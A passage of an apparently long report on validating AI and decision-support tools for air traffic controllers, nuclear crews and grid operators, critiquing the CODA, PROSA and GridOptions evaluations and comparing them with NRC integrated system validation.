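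Volunteers may be more interested in new technology than their colleagues are, which biases results in the tool's favour. Short training biases results against it, because participants are still looking for buttons. Novelty can do either, because some people are enthusiastic about a new display and others distrust it, and both reactions may fade within weeks. A team can't simply subtract these effects, but it can recruit by rota instead of asking for volunteers, train participants until their performance levels off, and bring some of them back a month later.

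*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared how nine experienced radiologists performed in the clinic and in a laboratory, where they reread mammograms they had already interpreted in the clinic. The researchers added abnormal cases to the laboratory set, as simulator teams add conflicts. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another.

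If being tested simply made people try harder, we might expect the opposite result. Perhaps readers care less about a laboratory reading because no patient is waiting for the result. The finding shows that the same experts can perform differently on the same material, and that a laboratory can exaggerate the differences between people. It doesn't establish that simulators underestimate controllers, who have a different job.

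Air traffic researchers can at least check whether a simulator reproduces an ordinary day. NASA's report on a simulation of Los Angeles airport includes controller surveys and comparisons of departure rates and taxi times. An airport can also measure those rates and times in real operations. If the simulated departure rate is far too high without the new tool, the result with the tool will be weak evidence too.

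Rare failures are harder to check. *AIRHILT* (2025), which presents a simulator for testing conflict detection with pilots and controllers, notes that public datasets contain few safety-critical events. Developers therefore construct scenarios with experts, but the gap between these scenarios and actual incidents remains a significant problem. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* notes that academic versions of the job often leave out the complexities of real operations. It instead uses NATS training exercises, in which the difficulties were at least chosen by professional instructors.

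### Developers who test their own tools

In most research projects, the organisations that build a tool also test it. Under CODA's plan for the October simulation, one partner explains the mental-state model to the controllers, then helps run the debriefings and analyse the results. The simulator's operator trains the controllers, runs the exercise and also takes part in the analysis. In March, operational and simulation staff were to discuss each run together afterwards.

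Developers have practical reasons to run the trials themselves. They know how the system works, and an outsider might misread the signal from a loose sensor as a sign that the controller is stressed. But a controller may hesitate to call a display useless in front of the person who designed it. Analysts also make many small decisions, such as whether to discard a run in which the software froze. If they know which condition the run belongs to, they may unintentionally be stricter with bad results than with good ones.

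Complete independence is expensive at TRL2, but some cheap precautions would remove much of the problem. Someone from outside the project can hold the debriefings and collect anonymous questionnaires. The team can write its rules for excluding data before the first run and have an analyst apply them without knowing which runs used the tool. If the display would reveal this, the analyst can work from aircraft tracks alone. By V3, when a provider may be about to spend millions, the team should have an independent evaluator who can publish an unfavourable result.

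### What small exercises do well

Small exercises are much better at finding faults than at proving their absence. If a confusing label would mislead one controller in three, an exercise with four controllers has an 80% chance of including at least one who is misled. One is often enough for the developers to see what is wrong with the label and change it. A fault that affects one controller in 20 has only a 19% chance of appearing in the same exercise, so the team will probably need a later, larger one to find it.

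The consequences of a mistake also differ between stages. If four controllers wrongly approve a weak idea at TRL2, the programme pays for another simulation, whereas wrongly approving a tool for live traffic puts passengers at risk. Problems arise when a later document cites a TRL2 exercise as evidence that the tool is safe.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A provider can't wait 1,500 years for the accident rate to become clear, so it relies on a safety case, a structured argument that a change is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. EUROCONTROL's 2001 requirement allows a combination of quantitative arguments, such as statistical analysis, and qualitative ones, such as professional judgement. The provider identifies what could go wrong, rates how severe the effects would be, sets a maximum probability for each hazard and specifies the defences that should keep its probability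 below that limit.

SESAR used this kind of reasoning in its safety assessment of improved conflict detection and resolution tools. The assessment covers normal operation, abnormal conditions outside the system, and failures inside it. Its safety criteria concern precursors, the more frequent events that can lead to an accident. One criterion allows no increase in conflicts that controllers create through a poor resolution strategy, "taking into consideration increase in traffic". That phrase needs a precise definition, because conflicts rise roughly with the square of traffic. With 10% more aircraft, a sector would have about 21% more conflicts even if the tool changed nothing.

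The heading tool can illustrate, with invented figures, how to combine the evidence. The hazard is that the tool proposes a turn that creates a new conflict, the controller accepts the turn, and every later defence fails.

| Step | Estimate | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The tool makes a proposal | 10 per hour in the sector | Logs from shadow mode |
| The proposal creates a new conflict | 1 in 1,000 | Fast-time simulation and recorded traffic |
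| The controller accepts it | 1 in 10 | Real-time simulation with planted errors |
| The remaining defences all fail | 1 in 100,000 | Incident data and a risk model |

Multiplying the four factors gives 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour in the sector. With 15 aircraft present, this is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, or 4% of EUROCONTROL's limit for the whole system. The human exercise then only needs to measure how often controllers accept a bad proposal, which is more manageable than showing that accidents are rare.

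Even that estimate is rough. If controllers accepted 2 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, and it should be wider if the 20 responses came from only four people. With an acceptance rate of 32%, the estimated risk would be about three times as high, though still below the limit.

Fast-time simulation can supply thousands of proposals for the second step, more than any team could collect with live controllers. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a digital twin that runs AI agents in fast time and scores them automatically. It also lets qualified controllers watch, question, interrupt and replay what an agent does.

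For the last step, analysts can use data from operational incidents. EUROCONTROL (2025) analysed serious European incidents from 2024, using data from air navigation service providers, to see how the safety functions performed. SafeOPS's *Integrated Risk Framework* builds on EUROCONTROL's accident-incident model to assess the benefits and hazards of predicting go-arounds. But such data come from operations before the new tool was introduced. If controllers pay less attention to the traffic when they use the tool, they may also recover from conflicts more slowly, which would make the old figures too optimistic.

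Multiplication also assumes that the defences fail independently. The heading tool and the short-term conflict alert might, for example, use the same faulty forecast of an aircraft's climb, which could both produce the bad turn and delay the alert. If the chance that all the remaining defences fail rose to 1 in 1,000 as a result, the estimate would be more than four times the limit for the whole system. More simulator runs may not reveal the shared forecast, but an engineer who knows where each system gets its data might spot it quickly, so hazard analysis has to come before the calculation.

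*Air traffic management accident risk, part 2* sharply criticises EUROCONTROL's requirement. It argues that claims for the method are overstated and lack sound evidence from real-world hazard analysis, and that responsibilities for safety are unclear. This criticism deserves attention because, as the heading-tool calculation shows, one unexamined assumption can change a precise-looking result a hundredfold. A safety case should therefore give a range for each step and explain which defences share data, equipment or people.

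Such calculations can still show that a risk exceeds its target. NLR estimated the collision risk of reduced vertical separation between aircraft in the African region. The technical part of the risk met its target, but the total did not, and NLR concluded that the region needed significant measures to reduce the number of vertical incidents.

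## What validation reports establish

Providers take much of the evidence for their safety cases from validation reports. According to CORDIS, a project writes a validation report after finishing the exercises for a maturity level, to consolidate their results. Most readers never saw the simulation runs, and a gate reviewer may read little beyond the summary table, so it matters how the team decided that a week of simulation justified an "OK".

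### The parts of a report

SESAR's reports follow a template, and most contain the parts below.

| Part | What belongs in it | What a reader should check |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises as run | Dates, participants, traffic, equipment, number of runs | Do the conditions resemble the intended use? |
| Deviations | Every change from the plan, with the reason | Does a change affect one of the criteria? |
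| Verdicts | A result for each success criterion | Is the criterion worded as in the plan, and do the figures support the verdict? |
| Confidence | Limits of the sample, the simulator and the data | Do the conclusions respect these limits? |
| Revised requirements | What the next version has to do differently | Has each fault led to a requirement? |
| Recommendations | Work for the next phase | Could anyone tell later whether a project had done it? |
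| Maturity claimed | The level reached, judged by the gate's criteria | What happened to the unmet criteria? |

Some safety and human performance findings may be in documents other than the validation report. CORDIS lists the JARVIS validation reports separately from the requirements, whose appendices contain the safety, human performance and performance assessments. SESAR's human performance assessment for improved conflict detection tools has its own plan, results and list of newly identified issues. Someone who reads only the validation report can therefore miss a problem that the human factors team found.

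### CODA's results against its plan

CODA held its exercise on predicting mental states in November 2024, a month later than planned. The final simulation took place on 17–21 March 2025 with four controllers, as Bonelli reported at a SESAR conference that December.

The prototype could help the controller only by handing whole flights to an AI. The plan had also included splitting the sector and asking network managers to regulate traffic, but technical constraints prevented this. At the low level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each proposal. At the high level, the AI received selected flights automatically, and the controller could take them back.

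The traffic samples seem to have changed as well. The plan called for one with a steady rise, one with a steep rise, and one with a steep rise followed by a steep fall. Bonelli describes one with a gradual rise, one with a gradual fall after high demand, and one with two sharp peaks separated by a quieter period. The new samples may well be better, because they show how controllers recover after a peak, but the change should be listed under deviations.

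The table compares the results that Bonelli presented with the five objectives in CODA's plan.

| Objective | Planned criterion | Reported result | Was it met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance | 60% favourable answers on each of ten statements | Better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, no significant change in workload | Probably, but Bonelli gives no percentages |
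| Safety | Level of safety maintained | Maintained in normal conditions, with fewer conflicts at peak traffic | Apparently, and conflicts are a better measure than the planned count of collisions |
| Operational efficiency | Flight time, fuel burn and deviation from planned duration slightly lower | Slight improvements | Apparently, though Bonelli gives no figures for the three quantities |
| Capacity | Throughput slightly higher | No measurable effect | No |
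| Cost efficiency | Flights per controller-hour slightly higher | No measurable improvement | No |

The two missed criteria should count as one, because both depended on the same number, which the traffic script largely fixed. The exercise therefore can't establish whether CODA increases capacity.

Bonelli nevertheless adds that CODA "will likely enable an increase in capacity". This is a prediction, though a plausible one, since a less stressed controller with fewer conflicts might be able to take more aircraft. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), who worked on the same project, are more careful in their later article on the assistant's design, *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*. They call the project's simulation results preliminary and warn readers not to take the expected benefit as a demonstrated gain in capacity,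 or CODA as a mature operational system.

The project has made conflicting statements about workload. CODA (2025) announced in July that the exercises had shown improvements in workload, stress and fatigue. The announcement still listed workload among the improvements when the team edited the page on 25 November, about a week before Bonelli reported no significant change in workload.

Both statements could be true. Average workload might have fallen too little to be statistically significant with four people, or controllers might have reported lower workload while their brain signals hardly changed. The announcement also covers all three exercises, whereas Bonelli was describing the last one. The team might also have revised its analysis, since CODA's *Technical results accomplished* (2025) links to a file labelled as the second submission of the full report, deliverable D6.3. Until the scores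 resolve the difference, "no significant change" is safer to cite. Bonelli doesn't say whether the improvements in stress, fatigue and vigilance were significant.

The results for each part of the system are more useful to a developer than the overall verdicts. Bonelli reports that the predictions of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well. The predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time, although the sensors measured all four states reliably. An assistant that predicts nearly constant vigilance can't use that prediction to choose a good time to hand over flights.

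The improvement in vigilance may have come from having an AI take some of the traffic, regardless of when it did so. The next exercise could test this by comparing CODA with a simple rule that hands flights to the AI whenever more than, say, 12 aircraft are in the sector. If controllers did equally well with the simple rule, a provider would have no reason to monitor them with scalp electrodes.

CODA's clearest finding concerns whether anyone can build an assistant that shares out work according to the controller's mental state, a research need for which the plan had no objective. The team built a simple one, and four controllers used it in a realistic simulation. They found its allocation of flights logical and efficient and its display fairly supportive, with room for improvement. This is a respectable result for a project that the team claims moved from TRL1 to TRL2.

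### Speech recognition at TRL6

After telling a crew to change heading, a controller usually has to enter the same instruction into the computer by hand. Automatic speech recognition can do this by converting "turn left heading two six zero" into a command and filling it in on the screen. The software is closely related to decision support but doesn't advise the controller, who still has to notice when the AI is wrong.

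PROSA's *D4.1.100-PJ.10-W2-96 ASR-TRL6 TVALR* (2023) is the validation report on automatic speech recognition from a SESAR project on tools for air traffic controllers. The project started at technology readiness level (TRL) 4 and aimed for TRL6. Different organisations built and tested four prototypes.

| Exercise | Controllers | What the software did | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid, November 2021 | Volunteers from the Madrid control centre | Highlighted the aircraft that was calling or being called, and kept a record of instructions | Call sign right in 84% of controllers' transmissions and 67% of crews' |
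| Rome, May 2022 | 6 | Filled in commands for the controller to confirm | Type of command right in 97% of cases, call sign in 78% |
| Oslo, September 2022 | Italian and Norwegian controllers, 5 of them in the main comparison | Obeyed spoken commands for a display of changing sector boundaries | No rates given |
| Braunschweig, October 2022 | 12 | Filled in the labels beside aircraft on the radar screen | Whole command right in 92.5% of cases and wrong in 2.4% |

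The 97% in Rome was measured against a much easier standard than the 92.5% in Braunschweig. In Rome, the software only had to recognise the type of command, such as a left turn, even if it assigned the command to the wrong aircraft, whereas in Braunschweig the call sign, type, value and every other element had to be correct. If errors in type and call sign were unrelated in Rome, the software got both right about 76% of the time (0.97 for type × 0.78 for call sign), before counting wrong headings and altitudes. Speech recognition has improved since 2022, so these rates are a poor guide to current products.

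The Braunschweig exercise produced the strongest evidence. Each of 12 Austrian controllers worked two runs with speech recognition software and two without, in medium and heavy traffic. The software cut the share of their time spent clicking to enter commands from 25.3% to 0.8%. While working, they also did a Stroop test, which typically involves naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour. People do better on this test when their main task leaves them spare attention. By this measure, workload was significantly lower with the software, and the controllers also rated their workload lower. Throughput rose by roughly one aircraft movement per hour.

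The Rome results were much weaker. Average workload rose from 2 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale, which PROSA attributes to poor speech recognition and the effort of switching the software on. The run without speech recognition always came first, so practice should have made the later runs easier. Average acceptance was 4.8, below the required minimum of 5. But controllers liked one function, which highlighted an aircraft when they spoke its call sign, and all six agreed it improved their situation awareness.

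### How four exercises became one verdict

PROSA judged 17 success criteria and found six met, ten partly met and one not met. It counted a criterion as met if every exercise that tested it succeeded, partly met if only some did, and not met if all failed. A partly met criterion may therefore have succeeded in three of four exercises or in only one.

The report also has a detailed appendix on each exercise. For seven of the 13 criteria tested in Rome, the verdict in the appendix is harsher than the one in the summary, and for only one is it milder. Some of the differences are large. The table converts percentages of the six controllers into numbers of people.

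| Criterion | What the Rome controllers said | Appendix | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information arrives in time | 1 of 6 found the delay in recognising commands acceptable | Partly met | Met |
| Errors stay within tolerable limits | 2 of 6 agreed that the software did not increase the potential for human error, 1 disagreed and 3 were neutral | Not met | Met |
| Trust is appropriate | 2 of 6 rated their trust as sufficient | Not met | Partly met |
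| Situation awareness does not fall | 3 of 6 said the software helped them maintain it | Partly met | Met |

PROSA's summary counts six of the 17 criteria as fully met, but by the appendix's verdicts only three were. The report doesn't explain the differences. Several organisations drafted it over eight months, so perhaps somebody updated the appendix but not the summary. A gate reviewer can find such mismatches in an hour by comparing the two tables.

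The plan required workload with the software to be the same as without it or lower. In Rome workload doubled, yet both tables record the criterion as met because five of the six controllers said the software helped them keep workload acceptable. Acceptable workload is a reasonable requirement, but it is easier to meet than the one in the plan.

Another criterion required recognition rates for different types of command to be within 2.5 percentage points of each other. The summary counts Braunschweig as a success, although the detailed analysis says the software missed the criterion there. Five of the 17 command types had recognition rates below 86%. PROSA points out that these five made up only 1.5% of recognised commands, which is a good reason to question the criterion but not to record it as met. The other recorded success was in Oslo, where the team saw no differences between commands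 but reported no recognition rates.

The wording of the capacity criterion also varies within the report. In one place workload has to be lower with speech recognition, in another it has to fall by 10%, and in a third it may stay the same. PROSA records the criterion as met because workload fell significantly in Braunschweig, but a statistically significant fall can be smaller than 10%.

The main text has "No deviation" under deviations from the plan, but the Rome appendix lists several. In one important deviation, the team asked controllers to estimate from memory how often they had corrected the software's output, because the log meant to record this was unavailable. The log could have helped show whether controllers caught the software's mistakes.

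PROSA describes the Rome results as having "a high level of significance" just after warning that nobody can rely on them as statistically significant. The quoted phrase presumably means that the simulation was realistic enough to be relevant. The form's space for reviewers from outside the project is empty, although the SESAR Joint Undertaking commented on the drafts and approved the final version.

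PROSA concludes that the work has achieved TRL6, though "only partly when considering just some validation exercises". This qualification is fair, but the executive summary omits it and states that the technology can reduce costs and workload while keeping the same level of safety.

### What the evidence can support

Validation reports are usually most convincing on technical feasibility. All four speech-recognition teams connected their software to a controller's workstation without disturbing its other functions. A dozen runs are enough to show this, because a failed connection is usually easy to notice.

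Validation reports are also useful for finding faults in the interface and turning them into requirements. In Rome, the software worked poorly unless controllers spoke very slowly, and controllers disagreed about whether to switch it on with a pedal or a key. The Rome team recommended training the software on local accents, accepting several commands in one transmission and recognising more call signs. In Oslo, the software responded so slowly that controllers avoided voice commands when they would have been most useful.

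A single participant's results can reveal a fault that an average would hide. The only woman among the Oslo controllers had lower speech recognition rates than most of her colleagues, and her rates fell during the exercise. One person's results can't show that the software works less well for women, but the next team should recruit enough women to find out. PROSA's recommendation to collect more representative speech data is too vague to ensure this.

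Acceptability is harder to generalise because it depends on the product. The Braunschweig controllers rated their trust at 8.3 out of 10, while the Rome controllers' trust was low. Averaging the two results, or concluding from them that controllers trust speech recognition, would be misleading.

These exercises were far too short to establish an accident rate or long-term effects. Each Rome controller had one day of measured runs, but after a year with the software, a controller may stop reading what it enters. Controllers may also learn to speak in a way that suits the software, and a later study would have to check whether crews still understand them as easily.

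The exercises provide little evidence about serious AI failures. Bonelli's claim that CODA maintained safety applies to normal conditions, and PROSA reports that the Braunschweig runs included very few abnormal situations. In the last Rome run, controllers deliberately used wrong call signs to test whether the software could help catch human mistakes. A tool that does this well can still mislead controllers when the tool itself is wrong.

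Everyday AI errors are easier to study with speech recognition than with conflict advice, because they occur often and a recording shows what the controller said. At Braunschweig's error rate of 2.4%, 2,000 commands would produce about 48 wrong entries, enough for a first estimate of how many of them controllers catch. PROSA reports far fewer missing entries in the radar labels with speech recognition than with manual input. Wrong entries that controllers leave in place are more dangerous than missing ones, because a colleague who sees a gap can ask about it but will probably believe a wrong altitude.

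### Should a missed benefit stop a concept?

PROSA met every criterion except a reduction in fuel burn. The team found that speech recognition did not change the aircraft's flight paths, so fuel burn stayed the same. This is unsurprising in hindsight, because the software mainly saves the controller from typing. The result does not justify abandoning the technology, but it does weaken any business case that counts on fuel savings.

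That correction can still determine whether a provider should buy the tool. Suppose a system costs €2 million a year, and the provider expects to gain €1.5 million from controllers' time and €1 million from fuel. Without the fuel savings, the provider would lose €500,000 a year. The gate should then stop the project or require a cheaper system, even if every controller likes the tool.

CODA is at a much earlier stage, and its exercise was a poor test of capacity. The missing capacity gain may therefore reflect a weakness in the plan, and is not a good reason to stop the project. But the gain matters to the project's case, since CORDIS's *COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant* lists higher efficiency, more capacity on demand and lower costs as expected benefits. The work should continue on condition that the next plan includes a capacity test that CODA could fail, such as raising traffic until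 the controller reaches a limit. If CODA then showed no gain, the project should stop unless the team could offer another reason for a provider to buy it, perhaps the reduction in conflicts.

Missed safety criteria need stricter treatment, because a benefit elsewhere can't make up for them. One product also shouldn't pass because of another's results, since a provider that buys the Rome software will not get Braunschweig's recognition rates. The gate could have confirmed a level for each prototype separately. On this evidence, the Braunschweig system probably merits TRL6 for filling in radar labels in normal conditions, while the Rome system needs another round of development and a new exercise first.

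## Validation in nuclear and power-grid control rooms

PROSA claimed TRL6 for its speech recognition even though it recorded ten criteria as only partly met. By contrast, a company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that crews can operate the plant safely from the completed control room design. If a crew fails a decisive test, the company must solve the problem before it can treat the design as accepted.

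The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) calls this test integrated system validation. Complete crews work through normal operations, equipment failures and emergencies on a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room and models the plant. NUREG-0711 is not law, but NRC reviewers use its criteria, so applicants have good reason to follow them.

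Applicants first check that the control room has every display and control the crew needs, and that each one follows human factors guidelines. They fix any significant problems before the crew tests begin. They can also send the NRC their test plan in advance, but it must already specify every scenario, measure and pass mark.

### Choosing the scenarios

No crew can face every possible event, so the applicant selects a sample. NRC reviewers expect it to vary in three ways:

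- Plant conditions range from start-up and refuelling to failed sensors, blank displays, loss of outside power and leaks of reactor coolant.
- Tasks include every human action that the plant's risk analysis rates as important, tasks that have caused trouble at other plants, and watching over automatic systems.
- Circumstances include those that provoke mistakes, such as a burst of alarms after a quiet spell, night work or poor lighting.

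Some scenarios have to go beyond the written procedures. The NRC's example is a broken tube in a steam generator, where radioactive water from the reactor heats clean water through thin tube walls. Radiation monitors on the clean side normally reveal the break. If they have also failed, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. The crew then has to diagnose the break from its knowledge of the plant.

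The NRC also warns applicants against favouring scenarios that are expected to end well, are easy to run on the simulator or resemble textbook accidents. CODA's objectives covered only nominal conditions, so they would not have met this guidance, although CODA was at a much earlier stage.

### Crews and evaluators

Participants should be licensed operators with a realistic range of age and experience. The NRC tells applicants not to use members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews known to be especially good. Participants train until their performance levels off, but they don't practise the test scenarios. Each crew then gets a similar mix of scenarios in a varied order. The applicant plans this mix because random assignment evens out differences only when there are many crews.

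No one who has ever belonged to the design team may join the validation team, because testers who expect a good result might unintentionally give crews small hints.

The rule is stricter than CODA's arrangement, in which the partner responsible for the mental-state model helped to run the debriefings. But the NRC allows validators and designers to work for the same company, and a validator may find it hard to fail a design their employer has spent years on. The NRC's staff can reduce this risk by agreeing on the pass marks beforehand and observing the trials.

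### Pass-or-fail and diagnostic measures

Applicants have to label every measure as pass-or-fail or diagnostic. Pass-or-fail measures determine whether the trials validate the design, and diagnostic measures help explain why a crew did well or badly. They must also justify each criterion with an engineering requirement, the performance of one or more existing systems, or expert judgement. The table applies these rules to the broken tube, with invented limits.

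| Measure | Limit | Type | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to isolate the damaged steam generator | 30 minutes | Pass-or-fail | The crew cannot control the leak in time |
| Reactor coolant level | Never below the safety limit | Pass-or-fail | The crew's response endangers the fuel |
| Time to find the right display | 20 seconds | Diagnostic | The menus may be causing the delay |
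| Workload rating | 7 out of 10 | Diagnostic | The crew may have had no capacity to spare |

A result that misses its criterion becomes a "human engineering discrepancy". The NRC expects applicants to correct any discrepancy that causes a pass-or-fail measure to fail or could reduce the safety margin below an acceptable level. They can leave a discrepancy with a lesser potential effect on safety uncorrected if they can justify it. They also have to consider discrepancies together, because several minor faults in one part of the control room may add up to a serious problem.

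Suppose a crew needs 34 minutes to isolate the steam generator because the display they need is two menus down. The designers move it to the main screen, which pushes another display off. Checking the new layout on paper would not show whether moving the second display causes a different delay. The NRC generally wants applicants to test a correction with the method that found the fault, so crews should run the scenario again.

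Small samples are a problem here too, since six crews can all pass a scenario that many other crews would fail. Specialists discuss whether inferential statistics are meaningful in control room validation in workshop papers published by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD NEA, 2021). The agency also reports that five experts ranked integrated system validation first among 11 topics on which the NRC might need new guidance.

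In NUREG/CR-6393, a supporting report from 1997, the NRC treats plant safety as something reviewers infer from evidence because they cannot observe it directly. The inference requires a realistic simulator, representative crews and events, suitable measures, unbiased test procedures and a sound step from the data to the conclusion. Reviewers also look for agreement between several methods with different weaknesses. This approach is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the choice of scenarios, since little can be concluded from six crews passing an easy one. NUREG-0711 also calls for a margin of error because real performance may vary more than test performance, so reviewers should be concerned if a crew takes 29 minutes to finish a task with a 30-minute limit.

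### How far this applies to AI in 2026

The nuclear industry tested AI advisers long before the current models existed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) jointly developed a method for choosing validation scenarios and applied it to two expert systems, programs that follow rules taken from specialists.

AI is now common at American nuclear plants, mostly for work with documents. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) cites an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had an offer to integrate AI into their operations this year, and that most accepted. Atomic Canyon's Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), for example, uses technical, regulatory and operational records to answer plain-language questions, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant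 for US nuclear fleet*. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that three industry organisations, including EPRI, helped develop and validate NIVA, but this does not mean that control room crews tested it in simulated emergencies.

The NRC's overview of its AI work, updated in November 2026, names no AI tool that has been through integrated system validation. The agency reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded in October 2024 that they could generally accommodate AI, with some gaps. The gap analysis behind this work found possible problems in 71 guides, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Unsettled questions include whether operators still need training on controls that an AI normally handles, and whether AI systems need a switch that hands control back to people.

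NUREG-0711 gives some guidance on which tools need a full validation. It calls for one when a change to the plant alters operators' tasks or makes them harder, though minor changes may be exempt. An assistant that helps an engineer find a maintenance record would probably be exempt. If shift supervisors started asking the same assistant about puzzling alarms, it would become part of how the crew diagnoses faults, and crews should then test it on the simulator. Managers might not notice this change, because nobody would have installed anything new.

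The broken-tube scenario would suit such a test well. An AI adviser trained mostly on tube breaks with working radiation monitors might misdiagnose a break as a faulty valve when the monitors have failed. The validation team could have the adviser give this wrong diagnosis and measure whether the crew still isolates the steam generator in time. The NRC already asks for situations designed to provoke human error, so the method would need little change.

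*The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) still describes integrated system validation as the way for applicants to show that operators can perform well in normal and abnormal conditions. Under a rule that the NRC completed this year for advanced reactors, its staff can review a design in more or less depth depending on how novel it is and how much it matters for safety. Morrow and Hughes Green, who work on human factors at the NRC, expect operators of these reactors to do little by hand and mainly supervise automation, but a simulator trial cannot easily reproduce six months of uneventful monitoring.

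Methods for validating AI are less settled. ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that an international project is considering validation protocols, among other topics. The project's participants concluded that an AI's ability to explain itself is not enough for uses with higher safety consequences.

### How a grid tool relieves an overloaded line

Electricity divides among all the routes between two points, and more of it flows along those with less opposition to current. Suppose 900 megawatts flow from northern wind farms to a southern city by two routes. The western route has half as much opposition as the eastern one, so it carries 600 megawatts and the eastern route carries 300. If the western line can safely carry only 500, it is overloaded, or "congested".

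The operator could pay power stations to change their output, but it is often cheaper to change the connections inside a substation, where several lines meet. If this sends the western power through a longer line and doubles that route's impedance, each route carries 450 megawatts and the overload disappears. But if the eastern line can carry only 400 megawatts, that line is now overloaded instead.

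Real grids have many lines and possible switching actions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that operators mostly explore the options by hand, using simulations and their own experience. The Dutch grid company TenneT uses a tool called GridOptions in its control room, which automatically searches for combinations of actions and looks up to 24 hours ahead. It keeps a set of good strategies that differ from one another, so an operator who can't use one substation because of maintenance may still have an alternative.

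*GridOptions Tool real world day ahead congestion management using topological remedial actions* reports that the tool's strategies were significantly better than both taking no action and the operators' known strategies. The tool searches for strategies by weighing the grid's physical limits against each strategy's complexity. The comparison is good evidence of the strategies' quality, but it doesn't show whether operators will choose well among them.

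### The GridOptions evaluation

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) examines how operators use GridOptions. All eight GridOptions users, senior operators at TenneT, took part one at a time in the control room. Each filled in a questionnaire about trust and acceptance, then worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding the overloaded equipment.

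None of the eight operators failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked only about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often. Three then came back for a few broader tasks, which the team recorded. They typically looked at the forecast with no action taken, found the congested hours and equipment, compared the proposed strategies and opened a drawing of the switching actions. Afterwards they rated their workload and the tool's usability.

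| Measure | Operators | Average score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 8 | 90 |
| Trust | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload | 3 | 0 |
| Match with the designers' expected steps | 3 | 100 |
| Consistency between operators | 3 | 99.3 |

The task results are the most convincing because they cover every current user and show where people needed help. TenneT can act on them by making the substation drawings clearer. The moderate trust score is also believable because the operators had little familiarity with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them.

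The workload score is less useful. Viebahn and colleagues want the results to serve as a baseline for future versions, but a score of zero cannot improve and may only mean that the tasks were too easy. The perfect match with the expected steps also calls for caution, because the published sequence comes from the recordings. The match would be more convincing if the team had published the steps the designers expected, as written down before the sessions.

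The team chose two of the three returning operators because they had done very well on the first tasks. It wanted to keep unfamiliarity with the tool from affecting the scores, and added a third operator with weaker results as a check. The NRC advises against selecting good performers and recommends training everyone until their performance levels off. TenneT had only eight users and could have invited all of them back.

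Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that none of the tasks included poor advice from the AI, and they suggest that stress or a heavy workload might change the results. A useful next test would give operators a strategy based on an outdated forecast that shows a line as working when it is now out for repair. The team could then see which operators notice the error before they telephone the switching instructions.

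### AI4REALNET's test environments

The GridOptions study received funding from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes the project's three simulators: Grid2Op for power, Flatland for trains and BlueSky for aircraft. The project has defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance indicators. Its software can imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures so researchers can measure how well an AI agent recovers.

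Operators work with the agents through an interface called InteractiveAI. Bessa's February 2026 presentation to an open-source energy group, *AINETUS*, shows a live view of the network, warnings about risks and suggestions that the operator can adopt. The project is also developing a way to predict when an AI agent will fail, which could help operators a great deal if the predictions come early enough and are usually right.

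The project has the GridOptions scores from operators for power, but CORDIS's report to September 2025 gives none for rail or air traffic. For those two fields, it describes simulators, AI methods and protocols for measuring workload, trust and user experience. One of the report's firmer findings, about the AI alone, is that an agent trained to imitate good solutions outperformed others that learned by trial and error. The project runs until March 2027, and according to Bessa's presentation, the integration of its components at RTE, the French grid company, was scheduled for April 2026.

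A shared set of 62 indicators should make it easier to compare tools across the three fields, but with that many, a few will probably improve by chance even if the AI makes no difference. Researchers should therefore name the few that matter most before each test, as the NRC's applicants do when they separate pass-or-fail measures from diagnostic ones.

### Testing to approve and testing to improve

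Nuclear validation tests a finished control room against set criteria, while the grid studies mostly test tools to improve them. The GridOptions study is a partial exception, because the tool was already in service and Viebahn and colleagues describe their research as "summative", meaning that it assesses a finished product. But they did not set minimum scores that the tool had to reach to pass.

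This is defensible for GridOptions because its users plan hours ahead, have time to check a strategy, and must telephone the switching instructions themselves. It would be harder to defend for a tool that advises operators minutes before an overloaded line disconnects.

One weakness of the nuclear approach is that a late test finds faults when they are expensive to correct. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness*, a paper on modernising nuclear control rooms, argues that a series of early evaluations gives more complete evidence of safety than a single late one. Early tests can cover more situations and leave time for changes. But each is run on a version that the designers may later alter, so even a long series can miss a fault that appears only when the displays, procedures and crew are combined.

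Like E-OCVM, NUREG-0711 recommends testing throughout the design process, but it reserves the word "validation" for the final design, whereas E-OCVM uses it for every stage. The NRC's usage is more useful to a grid company buying an AI tool, because a supplier could not present an easy trial of an early prototype as proof that the finished product works.

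## Clinical decision support, from silent trials to randomised trials

Engineers test a nuclear control room in a simulator because they cannot stage a real accident. Medical researchers can go further and compare real patients treated with and without an AI tool. They normally reach this comparison in four stages.

| Stage | Patients | Who sees the AI's output | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
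| Retrospective test | Past patients with known outcomes | Researchers | Is the AI accurate on stored data? |
| Silent trial | Current patients | Researchers | Is it still accurate on live data? |
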